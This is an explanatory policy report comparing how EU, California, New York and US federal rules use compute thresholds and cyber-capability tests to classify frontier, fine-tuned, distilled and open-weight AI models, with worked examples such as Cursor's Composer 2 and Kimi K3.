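Publishers of open weights can't see how people use downloaded copies unless someone chooses to send them the data. The same is often true of open-source software built around models. The developers of RLinf, a training framework, wanted to reproduce Cursor's method with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, Continue did not report whether people accepted its suggestions, so the developers modified it to send "accepted" when the user pressed Tab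 and "rejected" when the user did something else or waited ten seconds.

Developers of open-weight models can still learn from conversations in their own apps and APIs, but not from those that go through other hosts. Public collections of conversations only partly make up for this. For example, Liu and colleagues had to use conversations from older models because logs for newer ones were not available.

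In return, publishers get free help. Outside programmers make models run faster, adapt them to more kinds of hardware, compress them for smaller machines and report faults. Researchers and companies also publish what they learn. Moonshot AI, for example, could apply the lessons from Cursor's Composer 2 report to its next Kimi model. The report did not include Cursor users' coding sessions, which would have been more useful to a competitor.

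## How laws sort frontier, modified and open models

Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5, another company's model with weights anyone could download, and sold the result as Composer 2. A law on AI models has to determine which company is responsible for such a model and whether the model is powerful enough to need extra rules. As of December 2026, the EU, California and New York all start from the amount of compute used in training, while the US government uses a classified test of hacking ability.

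### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

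This is a low threshold. The Commission chose it because training a one-billion-parameter model on plenty of data typically takes about that much compute, and GPT-3 already passed it in 2020. The threshold is also only a guide, because a model's range of abilities matters too. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to sharpen images or forecast the weather is not general-purpose. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be good at many different tasks. A video generator such as Gemini Omni Flash may count as general-purpose in the EU, because the Commission thinks flexible video output can serve many purposes.

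Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The heavier duties apply to models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which is nearly the wording of the Seoul commitments. The Act presumes a model meets this test if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

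A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Because the model is compared with the best models of the day, the argument gets easier to make as those models improve. A company that trained a model in 2026 with as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would be above the threshold, but it would have a good case if the model scored far below the leaders.

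The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the criteria include benchmark results and reach, such as at least 10,000 registered business users. A small distilled model could therefore come under the heavier rules if it were capable or popular enough.

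These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

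### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a training-compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

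Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally.

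Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the governor had requested, advised against thresholds based on general company features, such as number of employees. A small company can build an influential model, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it applies the revenue test only to companies already above the compute threshold. But a start-up with little revenue could raise the roughly $150 million needed to rent chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and it would have only the lighter duties, no matter how capable its model was.

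New York's RAISE Act has moved towards California's SB 53. As passed in 2025, the act required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but the final version covers the same models as SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make detailed rules. Illinois legislators were also considering transparency rules for frontier developers when Bommasani and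 colleagues published their report in June 2025.

The table applies the compute thresholds to models from earlier sections. The figures for Composer 2 and Kimi K3 are estimates, and the others come from the 6ND formula or the developer.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | EU: general-purpose | EU: presumed systemic risk | California and New York: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
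| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ in pretraining | Yes | Too close to call | No |
| Composer 2 | About 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Probably between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Grok 3 | Above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model of summer 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. It was therefore probably a systemic-risk model under European law, but not a frontier model under California law.

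### The federal test of cyber ability

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities rather than by a compute threshold. It told officials to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section setting out these arrangements authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

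This resembles the risk-based definitions of "frontier" but covers only one risk. A small model that excels at breaking into networks could qualify regardless of its training compute. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging any threshold by when a developer can know whether it applies, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Developers can estimate compute before training and measure it fairly easily. The NSA's test measures something much closer to the danger, but a developer can't know the result until it has a model to test, and outsiders can't check a classified score. These drawbacks matter less while the scheme is voluntary. A company facing fines would have a stronger claim to know the threshold in advance.

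Members of Congress have proposed mandatory rules for frontier models, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

### How many models a fixed number covers

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two had used more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

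| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They assumed that total computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that training models for release would take 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of that year's training compute.

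They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The median forecast was then a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The number stays steady because, if the largest run and the total budget both grow fourfold, about as many runs of near-record size fit into the budget as before. These figures are yearly, while those in the table are running totals. Four years at 14 to 16 would add up to about 60 models, so the fixed EU threshold covers nearly three times as many by the end of 2028.

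The forecast differs from the number of models that regulators will have to supervise because it includes, for example, models sold only in China and leaves out versions that other companies modify. It also relies on a database of notable models, which misses some of the smaller ones. But the trend would still be upward even with fairly large errors in the assumptions, because a fixed threshold covers more models as large training runs become more affordable.

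The largest training run in December 2026 may have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if compute has kept doubling every six months since Grok 3. A moving threshold set at a tenth of that would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to California's fixed threshold and 13 times the EU's. If growth continued at the same rate, California's threshold would be as out of date in less than two years as the EU's was in December 2026.

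Developers rarely disclose the compute behind their largest training runs, which is a serious practical problem for a moving threshold. A company could start training below the threshold without knowing that a competitor's undisclosed run had already raised it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, sees a similar conflict in the EU between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

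The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold or add other indicators without new legislation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as in force in September.

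The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. This postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines don't seem to have changed. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the text of 18 July 2025 in May 2026. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dated the guidelines to 2026 but gave the same 10²³ threshold, so the date is probably a mistake.

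California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### What counts as training compute

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the EU's threshold for systemic risk may depend on how its training compute is counted. By the 6ND formula, its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The Commission also counts later training, so even a small amount of post-training should push the model over. But DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then trained V4 to imitate them, and under the Commission's guidelines a provider need not count the compute used to train the parent models in distillation. Much of the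 post-training might therefore not count. The guidelines also allow a 30% error margin, so two estimates made in good faith could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The distillation rule can leave out most of the compute behind a model's abilities. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 billion active parameters, then has it write 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 30 billion. Producing the data takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴:

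$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} + 6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 3.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The student is well below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although its teacher was ten times above it. But the guidelines also count the compute used to generate discarded data, so if the teacher wrote ten tokens for each one the company kept, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the student would be above the threshold. A developer copying another company's closed model through an API could only guess at this total, because it wouldn't know the size of the teacher.

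More efficient methods also make compute a weaker measure of ability. In small experiments, Patel and Han found a roughly 44-fold improvement in efficiency over six years. Large models may have gained less, but a given amount of compute clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability.

*Beyond Training* finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary approach attach no duty to the compute a model uses to answer questions. The paper suggests, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. OpenAI's o1-ioi is a real example on a smaller scale. Most of its gain in competitive programming came from writing thousands of programs and selecting among them, which would not count towards a training threshold.

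Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Bommasani and colleagues say that regulators should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter to identify companies that need a closer look. They find tests of dangerous capabilities and data on a model's actual use more promising for managing risk, although these become available later.

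Self-reporting is a weakness even in a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law relying on it can produce almost no compliance, citing an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Compute has an advantage here because data centre operators could in principle confirm the figure a developer reports.

How well a compute threshold works as a filter also depends on whether its results can be corrected. In the EU, a provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 has neither option, so it counts a weak model trained with 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model but not an excellent one trained with half that amount. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the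 frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Modified models in the EU

The European Commission considers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

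The earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100 million tokens took 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It is far below the threshold in every case:

| What the company knows about the original | Threshold, in FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | About 52,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 80,000 |
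| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | About 800 |

The last row shows an odd effect of the fallback rule. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, a company that can't find out the original compute reaches the threshold with 1/66 of the training compute that a company that knows it would need. The first company would still have to train on about 80 billion tokens, far more than most companies would use.

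The rule is relative so that it treats models of different sizes equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed compute threshold would cover companies that adapt large models but miss those that make equally extensive changes to small ones.

Composer 2 is one of the few modifications that probably qualify. If Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP were about a quarter of the total, as the earlier estimates suggest, Cursor itself used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the one-third threshold. The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, so the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 alone was below it. Cursor could argue that a coding model is not general-purpose, or that Composer 2 was not among the most advanced models. Kimi K2.5's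 compute and its share of the total are both uncertain, but Cursor would pass the one-third threshold even if only an eighth of its compute counted.

When a modifier becomes a provider, its basic duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed and summarise the new training data, but doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

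The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, so most companies that adapt models are free of a provider's duties, as it intended. The criterion is weak because compute measures how much training a company did, not what the training changed. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute, yet it may increase the danger more than extensive extra training in law or French. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards had significantly altered the systemic risk, but a company relying on the threshold would not expect this.

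When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it can be unclear whether the customer or the developer made the modification. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's servers is therefore less likely to count as the modifier than one that downloads a model and trains it itself.

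The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so the EU would count the two as one model, even though K3.1 Pro did much better in simulated cyberattacks. Moonshot AI would have to update its documents and risk assessments, but it would not have to start over as it would for a new model.

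### Modified models in California and New York

SB 53 deals with modified models through its definitions. A model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the person's own compute has to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so someone who fine-tunes a frontier model for $100 would not become a frontier developer.

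On that reading, SB 53 covers a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, because its own total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the developer instead publishes the weights after the first stage and a different company carries out the second, the finished model is the same and arguably counts as a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations, so the model has no frontier developer. The same could happen if two subsidiaries of one group divided the training, because SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't expressly add up their compute. However, a court might not accept an arrangement designed to avoid the law.

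Someone could argue instead that the compute from the original training run counts toward a modifier's total. The law would then cover someone who spends $100 fine-tuning a frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The narrower reading fits that aim better, though it leaves a gap. The gap has little effect while one developer supplies almost all the compute behind a frontier model, but it would grow if more companies adapted models on Cursor's scale.

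The original developer may still have to deal with modified versions of its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the agreement that accompanied the signing of New York's act. Under that agreement, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, a developer reporting an incident with it can describe the limits of what it knows. This makes sense especially for open weights, because the developer may learn about a modified copy only from the news.

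### The EU's exemption for open models

Providers of some open models don't have to write technical documentation for the EU authorities or for companies that build on their models, or appoint a European representative. To qualify, they must:

- use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and share the model
- publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use
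- charge nothing for access, use, modification or sharing
- have a model that doesn't count as a systemic-risk model

The exemption requires developers to release less than the Open Source AI Definition does, because they can keep their training code and most details of their data private. The reasoning is that published weights already provide a good deal of transparency. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so even exempt providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

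The licence conditions exclude several models that their developers or the press call open. The guidelines reject licences that require large users to get separate permission, which rules out Llama 4, whose licence has a limit of 700 million monthly users. Kimi K3's licence also fails, because companies above a revenue threshold must make a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Kimi K2's licence is harder to judge, because it only requires large companies to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow attribution conditions. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no special conditions for large companies.

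The Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The EU is more permissive in one respect, because the Commission accepts terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users.

A developer can earn money from an exempt model by selling optional support or a premium version. The developer loses the exemption if people can get the model only through its own paid service or its own free service with paid advertisements. It also generally loses the exemption if it requires users to provide personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security.

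The exemption does not cover models that count as posing systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models are the least likely to benefit. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify even if Moonshot AI switched to the MIT licence, because its training compute is probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. Small models are less likely to be excluded for this reason, but the exemption saves their developers only some paperwork.

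Some systemic-risk duties work poorly for models with published weights. A provider has to protect its model against theft, which serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights. It must also keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, although it can't see what people do with their own copies. A recall order from the Commission would not affect those copies.

These rules apply to foreign developers too. Uploading weights to a public website for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU, but a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the duties of the model's provider, even if it had no part in training the model.

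### Open weights in American policy

SB 53 does not exempt open models. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. This has mattered little so far because the leading open-weight models whose compute can be estimated appear to be below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The June 2026 executive order doesn't mention open weights. The voluntary framework that followed in August reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Such an exemption would spare their developers a delay of up to 30 days, but it would also leave the government without early access to the models it can control least after release. The government can test published weights as soon as they appear, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then others have them too.

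Governments have much more control over closed models than open ones, as Anthropic's case shows. On 12 June the Commerce Department demanded an export licence, which led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 1 July. Ten days before the demand, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models. The demand and the order don't formally conflict, because the disclaimer limits only its own section of the order and the Commerce Department acted under export law. But the effect on Anthropic's customers was much the same as if the law had required a licence for release.

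That instruction named two products without relying on a general threshold. Kumar and Manning describe an earlier American plan, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models to control. Naming products is faster and can be based on what a particular model can do, but other developers can't tell in advance whether their next model will be treated the same way.

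An export order can't withdraw published weights, and it is even less useful against Chinese open-weight models, because those enter the United States from abroad. To restrict them, the government would have to target American users, hosting companies or government suppliers.

Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese developers have copied American models and that Chinese models now have dangerous cyber abilities. Restricting the use of these models inside the United States would make copying less profitable, but an attacker could still download the weights from another country. A ban would also hurt American companies that build on Chinese models, as Cursor did. The companies that signed the July letter against premature restrictions argued that limits on open models would push innovation overseas.

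A rule for hosting companies would be easier to enforce than one for individuals, because there are far fewer hosts than users, but it would not stop people from running models on their own hardware. The US government is not banning Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou's 2026 article on the distillation dispute, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
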